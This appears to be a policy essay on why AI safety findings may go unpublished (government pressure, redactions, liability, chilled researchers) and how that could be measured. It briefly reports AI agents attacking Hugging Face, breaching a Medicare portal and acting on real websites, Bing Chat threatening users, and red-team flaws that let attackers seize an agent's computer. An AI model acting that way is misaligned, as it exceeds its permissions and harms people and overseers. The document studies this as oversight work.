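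The team finished its report, but NIST never released it. Several people familiar with the matter told Wired that the agency wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, officials acted on what they expected the new government to dislike, and no threat was needed. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the report never appeared but offers no direct knowledge of the reason. It notes that this was January 2025 and invites readers to "draw your own conclusions". NIST and its parent department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden, so the change of government may not have been the only obstacle.

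Security concerns could have justified leaving out the exact prompts, but they do not explain why NIST published nothing about how the products had failed.

The agency did publish related work. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, November 2025) describes a pilot in which NIST tested seven applications from five organisations. Its scenarios included a television guide that was not supposed to reveal spoilers, a much less sensitive subject than terrorism. The organisers of the Virginia exercise also wrote about it in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), which says they chose the attackers from the top scorers in an online contest with 457 entrants. They call the agency only an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", though they thank colleagues at NIST at the end, and they list none of the vulnerabilities. Someone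 who counted the programme's publications would find two and might not notice that the most damaging results were missing.

### Government tests in 2025 and 2026

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models, often with the companies' help. NIST (2025) announced in September that CAISI had found security issues in systems made by OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies had published accounts of the resulting improvements. OpenAI's account describes two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. The public had to wait for the finding but then learned what had been wrong, which is how a delay for security should work.

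Later that month, CAISI reported "shortcomings and risks" in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek under its own name. The public had learned of the flaws in American products mainly through the makers' announcements of repairs. Two cases are too few to establish a double standard, and OpenAI could repair specific flaws, while DeepSeek could not repair a general assessment of its models in the same way. But a study that recorded only whether a finding was published would miss who announced it and how.

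In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House directors about the reported pause and urged them to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued partly on commercial grounds, saying that published research helps American companies build better models and tests. In the letter (Budd, 2026), he cited the DeepSeek evaluation as an example of CAISI's work.

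If the newspaper was right, CAISI's researchers were following an order rather than censoring themselves. They may also have had reasons for caution. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre's previous director, Collin Burns, who had come from Anthropic, was pushed out after four days. No public evidence shows that his departure changed what anyone else at CAISI wrote.

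Published results are also of limited use if readers do not know what the test involved. In August the White House went through its framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not release it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A company could then announce that its model had passed, and people who had not seen the framework could not judge how hard the test was.

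Government testers may not get access to a model at all. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The institute therefore had no findings on that model to publish or withhold.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest case of a government penalising an AI company over a safety dispute involves Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic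 sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views.

More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a court brief, warning that punishing the company would chill open discussion of AI's risks across their field. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and its allies filed a brief in June supporting Anthropic's request for judgment without a trial, as Noble and McSherry explain. The government replied that it had reacted to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, which it considered conduct, not speech, and that nobody had restricted what the company could say. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, provisionally sided with Anthropic. An appeals court in Washington then declined to suspend a related designation.

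The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about a test result. But Anthropic refused partly because it considered current models, its own included, too unreliable to control weapons without a human. Another company with a large government contract might now keep a similar doubt to itself for fear of losing the contract. Schauer counted the loss of a government benefit among the penalties people fear.

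The briefs predict such silence but do not document it. The employees who signed were willing to speak, and Anthropic went on publishing unfavourable findings about its models. A chilling effect would be easiest to find at companies that stayed out of the case, but those companies had good reason not to explain why they stayed out.

### What OpenAI's staff could say

Some pressure comes from employers. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and the agreement barred those who signed from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity.

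A threat can deter people without ever being carried out. Suppose a former employee thinks that publishing criticism carries a 5% chance of losing 85% of their wealth. The average loss is about 4%, but someone who finds every halving of their wealth equally painful would give up about 9% to avoid the risk, so they would need a strong reason to publish.

OpenAI released most former employees from the promise later that month. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI's risks. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The release had not made everyone feel safe, though current employees had other reasons to hide their names, such as keeping their jobs.

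Wired reported in December 2025, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish its staff's research on AI's economic harms and preferred favourable results. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left that September, had told colleagues that his team was being drawn into advocacy for the company. Jason Kwon, who had also defended OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits, told staff that the company should help solve the problems it raised because it was putting the technology into the world. OpenAI defended its economists' work as rigorous.

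If managers rejected a paper because it might hurt sales, they suppressed it, whereas a chilling effect would mean that economists stopped proposing such papers because they feared for their careers. The reports do not identify a completed paper that OpenAI suppressed, so it is hard to tell whether either happened, or which happened more often.

In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft repaired the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that publishing one was not in the company's public relations interest. This is an inference from Microsoft's incentives, and the company may also have worried that a report would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it.

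### Why a written warning can be costly

To win a negligence case in the United States, an injured person must generally show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The case depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen the danger. An internal test that predicted the danger is strong evidence that it could, and the injured person can demand to see the results during the lawsuit.

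One well-known rule, from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose an engineer writes in an email that a flaw in a chatbot has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of damage and would cost $1 million to repair. The expected harm is $2 million, twice the cost of the repair, so a company that leaves the flaw in place looks careless. Without the email, the company's lawyers could argue that nobody knew about the risk, and the injured person would have to pay experts to show that somebody should have known.

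Casper and colleagues point to *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a case about the Ford Pinto. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision, and the court found that about $15 of improvements per car would have made it much safer. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Casper and colleagues also quote a legal guide for companies, which warns that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design problem may later implicate the company. They conclude that companies will tend to avoid documenting dangers unless the law requires it.

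Fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from testing for dangers or keeping records of them, but the law also gives them reasons to do both. A company that never tests for an obvious danger may be negligent for that reason alone. Courts can punish a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit, and a record of tests and repairs can help its defence. Lawyers may therefore prefer that staff send sensitive analysis to them, because the law usually protects confidential requests for legal advice from disclosure, though not the underlying facts. The company still learns about the danger, but fewer people see the analysis and nobody is likely to publish it.

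No AI company is publicly known to have withheld a particular safety finding on legal advice. The nearest example involves Meta's social media research. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams in Washington, D.C., found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised staff to block or alter research on harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. Meta called the discussions routine and denied deleting any findings.

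AI companies now have more reason to think about how a plaintiff would read their reports. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a company has published earlier cases of agents breaking rules, a plaintiff can more easily argue that it could have foreseen the next one.

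Liability also makes missing findings harder to count. If an employee mentions a danger in a meeting and nobody writes it down, no draft or test record will show it.

### The redactions at Anthropic

The best-documented case of withheld evidence concerns trade secrets. In 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

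In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

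Readers can still see part of the basis for the estimate. On Anthropic's version of a widely used index of AI abilities, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. That range runs from a speed-up that would hardly matter to one that would be alarming. METR's central judgement therefore depends heavily on evidence that outsiders cannot check, and METR thought much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

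Earlier redactions had mattered much less. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it removed some details of a checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning and context about an interim report. Sato, who wrote about the evaluation for METR, explained that none of this affected its conclusions. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had no specific redactions to comment on. However, the report relied on internal evidence that it did not include, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

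The share of a report that a company blacks out is a poor measure of how open the company is. An evaluator who sees more confidential material has more that the company may want to remove, while a report written without access contains nothing confidential to remove. The heavier redactions may therefore reflect greater access as well as growing secrecy.

Anthropic also let METR publish findings that embarrassed it. The company's public risk report in August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and described an overall effect above 2 as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk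 of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned about the doubt nearly three months late, and only because an evaluator had seen both versions.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for METR's full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the material was commercially sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

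Byrne has a good point, because a rival cannot learn from a document that only the committee reads. Anthropic could answer that each new reader makes a leak more likely, and that other parliaments would ask for the same access. But a wish to protect trade secrets explains refusing to publish the evidence much better than it explains refusing to show it to anyone in confidence. If Anthropic refused the confidential request too, outsiders would have more reason to suspect another motive.

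### What evaluators may publish

The evaluator's contract determines whether readers learn that a company has redacted a report. Anthropic's agreement with METR gave the company a right to redact, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had used it and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing text. If an evaluator can't disclose redactions, a report could look complete even with its most damaging evidence removed.

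In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company states that it cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI states that the four organizations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but that it can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

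These terms protect publication much better than a simple confidentiality agreement would, but a company that cannot veto a report can still keep an awkward subject out of the agreed scope. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face review, for example, left out the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses how much to reveal when an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety rules. The options range from nothing to a detailed report with follow-up actions. Under the "minimalist" option, the company would publicly acknowledge only that a review took place, so its announcement would be the same whether or not it had followed its rules.

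Self-censorship can also happen before the evaluator writes anything. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back in interviews, and that company lawyers may need to oversee which documents a reviewer sees. But they cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior management. An outside reviewer can therefore bring out findings that would otherwise stay within a single team.

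An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it takes no money. METR's record with Anthropic is evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that companies cut off evaluators who criticize them. After METR published its critical review of the February risk report in May 2026, Anthropic gave it more access. Other evaluators are less well known and might not expect the same treatment.

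### The disclosures of 2026

AI companies published a good deal of unflattering information about themselves in 2026. By 16 October, OpenAI had described 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune. That month, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations as a result. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed Anthropic's August report for revealing alarming information that the company did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

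Fear did not silence everyone with inside knowledge. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". Both men made general criticisms, which are weaker evidence that staff felt free to disclose test results. People who resign also no longer need to worry about being dismissed, so we can infer little from their openness about colleagues who stayed.

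This evidence makes it implausible that companies hide every unfavourable finding, but it doesn't show what share they hide. Nineteen published cases would be 95% of 20 findings but less than 10% of 200. The number of disclosures can also rise while the share disclosed falls. If a company disclosed 10 of 50 incidents one year and 30 of 200 the next, disclosures would triple, but the share made public would fall from 20% to 15%.

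The published cases may also be unusual. When an agent breaks into somebody else's system, the victim may discover it and tell the press, so the company has a reason to speak first. When a model fails an internal safety test, there is no outside victim to reveal it. Even incidents with outside victims came out slowly. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September. The company may have discovered the breach only after its monitoring improved, or lawyers or a public relations team may have delayed the announcement.

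### What the law compels and protects

Legislators have begun to reduce companies' discretion over what they report. After the Hugging Face attack, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked the government what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Several American states have already passed laws instead of relying on voluntary commitments.

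California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers. An Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

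The California definition covers only deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. If a company found in a test that its chatbot helped teenagers plan violence, it would normally not have to report this under the rule. The public will not see individual reports, because the state plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries.

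SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them or silence them by contract if they have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An agreement like the one OpenAI used until 2024 could not lawfully stop such a report. But the protection covers reports to the authorities or certain people inside the company, not papers or interviews. It does not extend to outside testers or staff of contracted evaluators such as METR.

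The audits in Illinois could uncover findings that no employee dares to report, since an auditor will examine the company whether or not anything has gone wrong. But auditors depend on records, and the threat of negligence claims gives companies a reason to keep fewer records. Casper and colleagues therefore want the law to require documentation, with a redacted version for the public and a full one for the authorities.

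SB 53 partly addresses the withholding of findings. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they must publish, but they have to describe the kind of information removed, justify the removal as far as their reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years.

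## How the effect on AI safety research could be measured

Researchers need to know how many findings existed to work out how many are missing. Medicine and social science have a few complete lists of studies, made before anyone knew the results, and AI safety researchers could make similar lists. Until then, they would have to rely on published papers, experiments and confidential surveys.

### Lists made before the results

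A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, and the agency receives the plans before the trials begin. Turner and colleagues used FDA files to list 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, then searched journals for published results (*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, 2008).

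| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with it | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those 51 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged only 51% of the 74 to be positive.

In this case 97% of positive trials were published, but only 39% of negative ones, even counting the 11 that authors presented as positive. Nothing suggests that anyone threatened the authors, and the companies obviously stood to profit from good results. So if a register showed that AI researchers publish negative findings less often than positive ones, that would not be evidence of fear. Better evidence would be a gap that widened when a threat appeared, and widened most among the researchers exposed to it.

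Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, distinguished unsubmitted papers from rejected ones. They used the records of TESS, a programme that pays for survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They could establish the result and publication status of 221 of the 249 experiments TESS ran between 2002 and 2012.

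Researchers published about 60% of the experiments that clearly supported their hypotheses, 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results. They never wrote up 65% of the null results. Once they wrote a paper, its result made no significant difference to whether it was published, so most of the loss happened before any editor was involved. Franco and colleagues received detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen thought that such results had no chance of publication, and nine had given other projects priority.

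The antidepressant trials are a closer parallel to an AI developer's own tests than TESS is, because a failed trial was bad news for the company that paid for it. A null result in TESS disappointed its author but did not embarrass anyone. The TESS figures show how many results can go unpublished just because their authors expect little interest in them.

Publication bias has since fallen in both cases. In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials that journals reported as negative had risen from 11% to 47%, after medical journals and then US law began to require public registration of trials. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025) found that TESS researchers still tended to leave null results unwritten, but much less than in the previous decade. Publication habits can therefore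 change a good deal without any change in political pressure.

Among the newer drug trials, six of the 15 negative ones were never published, and five of those six tested one company's drug, vilazodone. A few developers make most of the AI models that researchers test, so one company's policy could similarly account for most of the missing findings.

### What an AI register would contain

No such list exists for AI evaluations. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that the conferences and journals that publish AI research do not require authors to register experiments in advance. A register that could reveal withheld findings would need at least these entries:

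- the model and version, the tester, the funder and the terms of access, including who may cut or veto the report
- the planned tests, and the result that would count as a failure
- the date the tests ended and a one-line result
- where and when the result appeared, and whether the paper named the developer
- for anything unpublished after a year, the reasons, chosen from a fixed list.

The second entry has a precedent in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, developers should state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered those criteria beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites a draft protocol, Prep-eval, for registering and reporting AI evaluations in general.

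Someone would have to compare each paper with its entry in the register, as well as record whether it appeared, because a published paper can still obscure a negative result. According to *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases*, which followed 105 antidepressant trials, journals published 15 negative trials as negative, but five of those papers still described the treatment as effective in the abstract. Two of the trials in the 2022 study were published only in a joint analysis with a positive result. An AI developer could similarly hide a bad failure on one safety test by publishing only the average of ten.

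Entries should also begin as early as possible. In *Knowledge Production Processes*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese followed applicants to TESS from funding request to publication, including whether rejected applicants went ahead with their studies anyway. A similar record for AI would capture some of the projects dropped before any testing. It would still miss "Blake", the early-career scientist who changed topic, because Blake never wrote a proposal for the abandoned work.

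The FDA's files are complete because a company cannot sell a drug without them. US law does not require similar approval for an AI model, and a frightened tester could stay off a voluntary register. Journals have some influence. In 2004 leading medical editors announced they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the next year registrations rose by 73% in five months, as Turner and colleagues report. But such a rule gives someone who has decided not to publish no reason to register.

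Funders are better placed because they know which studies they paid for. A foundation that had supported 200 AI evaluations could repeat the TESS study without waiting for a register, by asking its grantees what they found and what happened to the results. It should keep the list of evaluations confidential until the tests are over, because a company could use a public list of planned tests to work out whom to threaten.

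### A study of published papers

Researchers without such a list can still test whether negative findings became rarer among exposed authors. Rohner and colleagues' study of economists is a useful template, but safety findings are harder to classify than flagged words.

The first step is to collect every paper, report and blog post that tests an AI system for safety, from before and after the threat. The search should use words for methods, such as "evaluation" or "red teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws), rather than words for failure, which frightened authors would remove. Researchers should count each study once, on the date it first became public.

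Next, researchers have to decide whether each paper reports a negative finding about a named developer or agency. Some model fails part of nearly every new safety benchmark, so a loose rule would count most papers as negative. A stricter rule might count a paper only if its authors conclude that a particular system falls short of a stated standard. Papers that test an unnamed system, such as "a leading commercial chatbot", would go in a separate category, because leaving out the name may be self-censorship.

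A language model can do most of this reading. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles, and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in the abstract. However, a research team could try several models and keep the one with the most striking answer. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. The researchers registered their full procedure in March 2026, then ran it on models released afterwards.

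Two people should then classify a random sample by hand, without seeing the authors' names or the date. Suppose they find that the language model labels 90% of negative papers correctly but also labels 5% of the others as negative. A true fall in the share of negative papers from 20% to 10% would then appear as a fall from 22% to 13.5%. The smaller difference would be harder to detect, but it would still be a fall.

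Errors that change over time are a bigger problem. If exposed authors begin to describe failures more gently, the language model may miss more of them, and the softer wording will be counted as a drop in published negative findings. The hand check should therefore measure accuracy separately for exposed and less exposed authors, before and after the threat. Classifying the results tables as well as the abstracts would also help, because softer wording doesn't change a reported failure rate.

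### Who counts as exposed

The study must base each person's exposure on their job before the threat began, or it will misclassify people who moved to safer jobs in response as having been safe all along. Rohner and colleagues used each economist's last university before 2025 for one of their comparisons. If the threat is to AI researchers' funding, a university's dependence on federal money would again be a reasonable measure of exposure. If the threat is a lawsuit, the study could compare independent testers with those whose employers have lawyers.

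Immigration status is much harder to determine because papers do not state it. Guessing it from surnames would misclassify many citizens. Public CVs often show where someone earned their first degree, but many immigrants have since become citizens. If half the people in the "exposed" group are citizens whom the policy does not affect, a fall of 10 points among noncitizens will look like a fall of 5.

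Recording authors' probable citizenship next to their criticisms of AI companies also raises an ethical problem, because the spreadsheet would be useful to anyone who wanted to punish them. Researchers could more safely ask authors about their status in a confidential survey, or sort them into broad groups and delete the individual records.

### How many papers it would take

Assume that 20% of safety evaluations report a negative finding about a named developer or agency. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. The number of papers needed in each group is then:

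n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p × (1 − p) over the groups] / d²

The number of papers needed in each group is 7.84 × (the sum of p(1 − p) across the groups) / d², where p is the share of negative papers in a group and d is the fall to be detected. To detect a fall from 20% to 17.5%, a simple comparison of two groups needs 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.144) / 0.025², or about 3,800 papers in each. Difference-in-differences compares four groups (exposed and less exposed, before and after), and each adds its own random variation. If the share is 17.5% in one group and 20% in the other three, the sum rises to 0.624, so each group needs about 7,800 papers.

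| Fall to be detected | Simple comparison, papers per group | Difference-in-differences, papers per group | Total for difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 17.5% | 3,800 | 7,800 | 31,400 |
| 20% to 15% | 900 | 1,900 | 7,600 |
| 20% to 10% | 200 | 450 | 1,800 |

The figures for economists suggest that these calculations are realistic. Rohner and colleagues analyzed about 15,000 US papers, and their estimated fall of 2.5 points just missed statistical significance. If that is the true fall, a study with the same precision would reach significance only about half the time.

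AI safety has far fewer papers. If the field published 50 evaluations a month, ten of them (20%) negative, it would produce 1,800 in three years but take about 52 years to produce 31,400. A study of three years of published papers could therefore detect a halving of negative findings, but not a subtle effect.

Even these numbers are valid only if the papers are independent of one another. Ten papers from one laboratory whose director decides to avoid a subject provide much less information than ten papers from separate teams.

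### The visa policy as an on-off test

The US visa policy on "censorship" gives researchers an unusual chance, because it began in May 2025 and a court suspended it in July 2026. If the policy deterred noncitizens, their share of negative findings should fall relative to citizens' while it was in force and recover afterwards. These invented percentages show the pattern:

| Share of papers with a negative finding | Before May 2025 | Policy in force | After the suspension |
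|---|---|---|---|
| Noncitizens | 20% | 14% | 18% |
| Citizens | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Difference | 0 | −5 points | −1 point |

A gap that opens and then closes is better evidence than one that only opens, because any other cause would have to start and stop at about the same times. But a gap that stayed open would not show that the policy was harmless, since fear and new habits can persist after a threat ends.

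The starting date is also uncertain, because the instruction about content moderation came only in December 2025. The researchers should choose the date for the main result in advance, then report the result for the other date as a check. Otherwise they could pick the date that gave the larger effect.

Research takes too long for publication to change sharply in July 2026, but an author with a finished manuscript could release it within weeks. An early recovery in publication would therefore suggest that people had been holding back completed findings, and a recovery in 2027 would be consistent with researchers returning to topics they had abandoned.

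Unlike most research, evaluations can often show the minimum time their results went unpublished, because they usually name the model version they tested and companies withdraw old versions on known dates. If a paper appears in September 2026 about a version that its maker withdrew in March, the authors must have had the results for at least five months. A cluster of such papers by noncitizens soon after the suspension would be the closest thing in the published record to direct evidence that findings were withheld. This method would miss delays by authors who repeated their tests on a newer model before publishing.

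Other court rulings complicate the test because either of them could have made noncitizens less anxious, whatever they thought of the "censorship" policy. In August 2026 a federal judge struck down a separate policy that had suspended immigrant visas for people from 75 countries, according to ABC News' *Judge strikes down Trump administration policy that suspended immigrant visas* (2026). In November another judge struck down limits on how long foreign students and journalists could stay, according to The New Indian Express' *US judge tosses new visa rules for foreign students, journalists* (2026).

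A further comparison by research topic could separate these influences. The "censorship" policy targeted work like content moderation, whereas the other two applied regardless of what a person studied. If noncitizens who test chatbots for harm to teenagers recovered more than noncitizens who test whether models sabotage code, the "censorship" policy would be the more likely cause. This comparison would bring the number of groups from four to eight, and detecting a 10-point effect would take about 950 papers in each.

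Those numbers can't be reached yet. If 50 evaluations were published a month, about 675 papers would have appeared while the policy was in force, or about 340 each from citizens and noncitizens if the two groups wrote equal numbers. With as many papers from before the policy, the share of negative findings among noncitizens would have to fall from 20% to below 9% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. By early December 2026, fewer than 250 papers would have appeared since the suspension.

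### Other reasons the numbers might change

The number of negative findings may change because models have become safer, or more dangerous as they gained abilities. The best way to rule this out is to compare exposed and less exposed authors who tested the same version of the same model. But if exposed authors avoid the worst models, this comparison misses part of the chilling effect. An independent team could run a fixed set of tests on every major model to show how many failures there were to find.

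If researchers publish less because their access has changed, the drop can be mistaken for an effect of fear, as in the case of X, so the study should keep a dated record of each company's terms and prices. Research on downloadable models offers a partial check, because a company cannot cut off copies that people already have.

The surge in papers written with AI is a newer problem. arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted before peer review), received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold over those two years (Avasthi 2026). Suppose a field had 100 evaluations, 20 of them negative, and AI tools added 100 minor ones, five of them negative. The negative share would fall from 20% to 12.5% even though no one had withheld anything.

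Extra papers produced with AI would cancel out in the comparison only if exposed and less exposed authors used AI to the same extent. A safer method is to follow people who were already publishing evaluations before the threat and record whether each published at least one negative finding in a given period. Extra minor papers would then affect the result much less, although the study would exclude newcomers to the field.

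AI could also hide a chilling effect. The TESS researchers often left results unwritten because a paper seemed more trouble than it was worth, and AI has made papers much easier to write. If researchers now publish more of those results but withhold others out of fear, the total number of published negative findings may not change.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month, with three under consideration at a time. The court clarified how much of the visa policy it had suspended that same day, so the two events can't be separated by date. Avasthi points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. A researcher with three finished papers might therefore hold back the one most likely to cause trouble with moderators.

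The cap may have had little effect on total submissions. It applies to the person who submits, so large teams can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) expected. Submissions rose again in October to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Small groups and lone critics have fewer colleagues to share submissions with, so their output could fall while the total rises.

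arXiv's earlier rules could be more misleading. Gault (2026) lists several:

- In late 2025 it stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science.
- In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one.
- In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit low-quality AI-generated work.

Critiques of a company's safety practices are often position papers, and arXiv's rule against position papers came shortly before the December 2025 instruction on visas. A drop in critiques on arXiv that winter might therefore be due to the rule rather than fear. The rule did not affect ordinary research papers, according to The Decoder, so the study should analyse test results and critiques separately and look for critiques on other websites.

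### A vignette experiment

Many of these problems disappear if experimenters can assign the threat at random. In a vignette experiment, they vary one or more details in a short description of a situation, and people read it and say what they would do. For example, an AI researcher might read that they had tested a popular chatbot, that it gave 13-year-olds advice on self-harm in 30% of conversations, and that a colleague had confirmed the result.

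One group would read nothing more. The others would also read that the company had threatened to close their account, that its lawyers had sent a letter, that a federal grant was due for renewal or that a visa application was pending. Everyone would then choose to publish in full, publish without the company's name, tell only the company, share the result with close colleagues, wait or do nothing. The intermediate options matter because *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* found that testers often respond to uncertainty by sharing less rather than staying completely silent.

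Half of the people who receive a legal threat, and half of those who don't, should read that the chatbot passed the test. If a lawyer's letter reduces publication of a failure from 80% to 70% and leaves publication of a pass at 80%, the chill specific to negative findings is 10 percentage points. Detecting it would take about 540 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 2,200 in all. A simpler experiment that described only failures would need about 290 people with a threat and 290 without. If that experiment had only 300 people in total, the fall would have to be about 14 points to be detected.

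Each person could judge several vignettes, which would produce more answers from a small field. But after two or three, many would notice that only the threat had changed and guess the study's purpose, so the main result should come from the first vignette each person reads.

The same design could test competing theories of the chilling effect. If vague law deters people because they fear legal error, a letter citing an unclear rule should reduce publication more than one citing a rule that plainly does not apply. If conformity matters more, adding that three colleagues have published similar results should increase publication. Another version could include a safe harbor to measure how much it reverses the drop in publication.

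An experiment could also compare four versions, one with no threat, one with the threat of a lawsuit, one with the threat of an account ban, and one with both. This would show whether either threat alone is enough to stop a project. The evidence before the US Copyright Office was not enough to answer that question.

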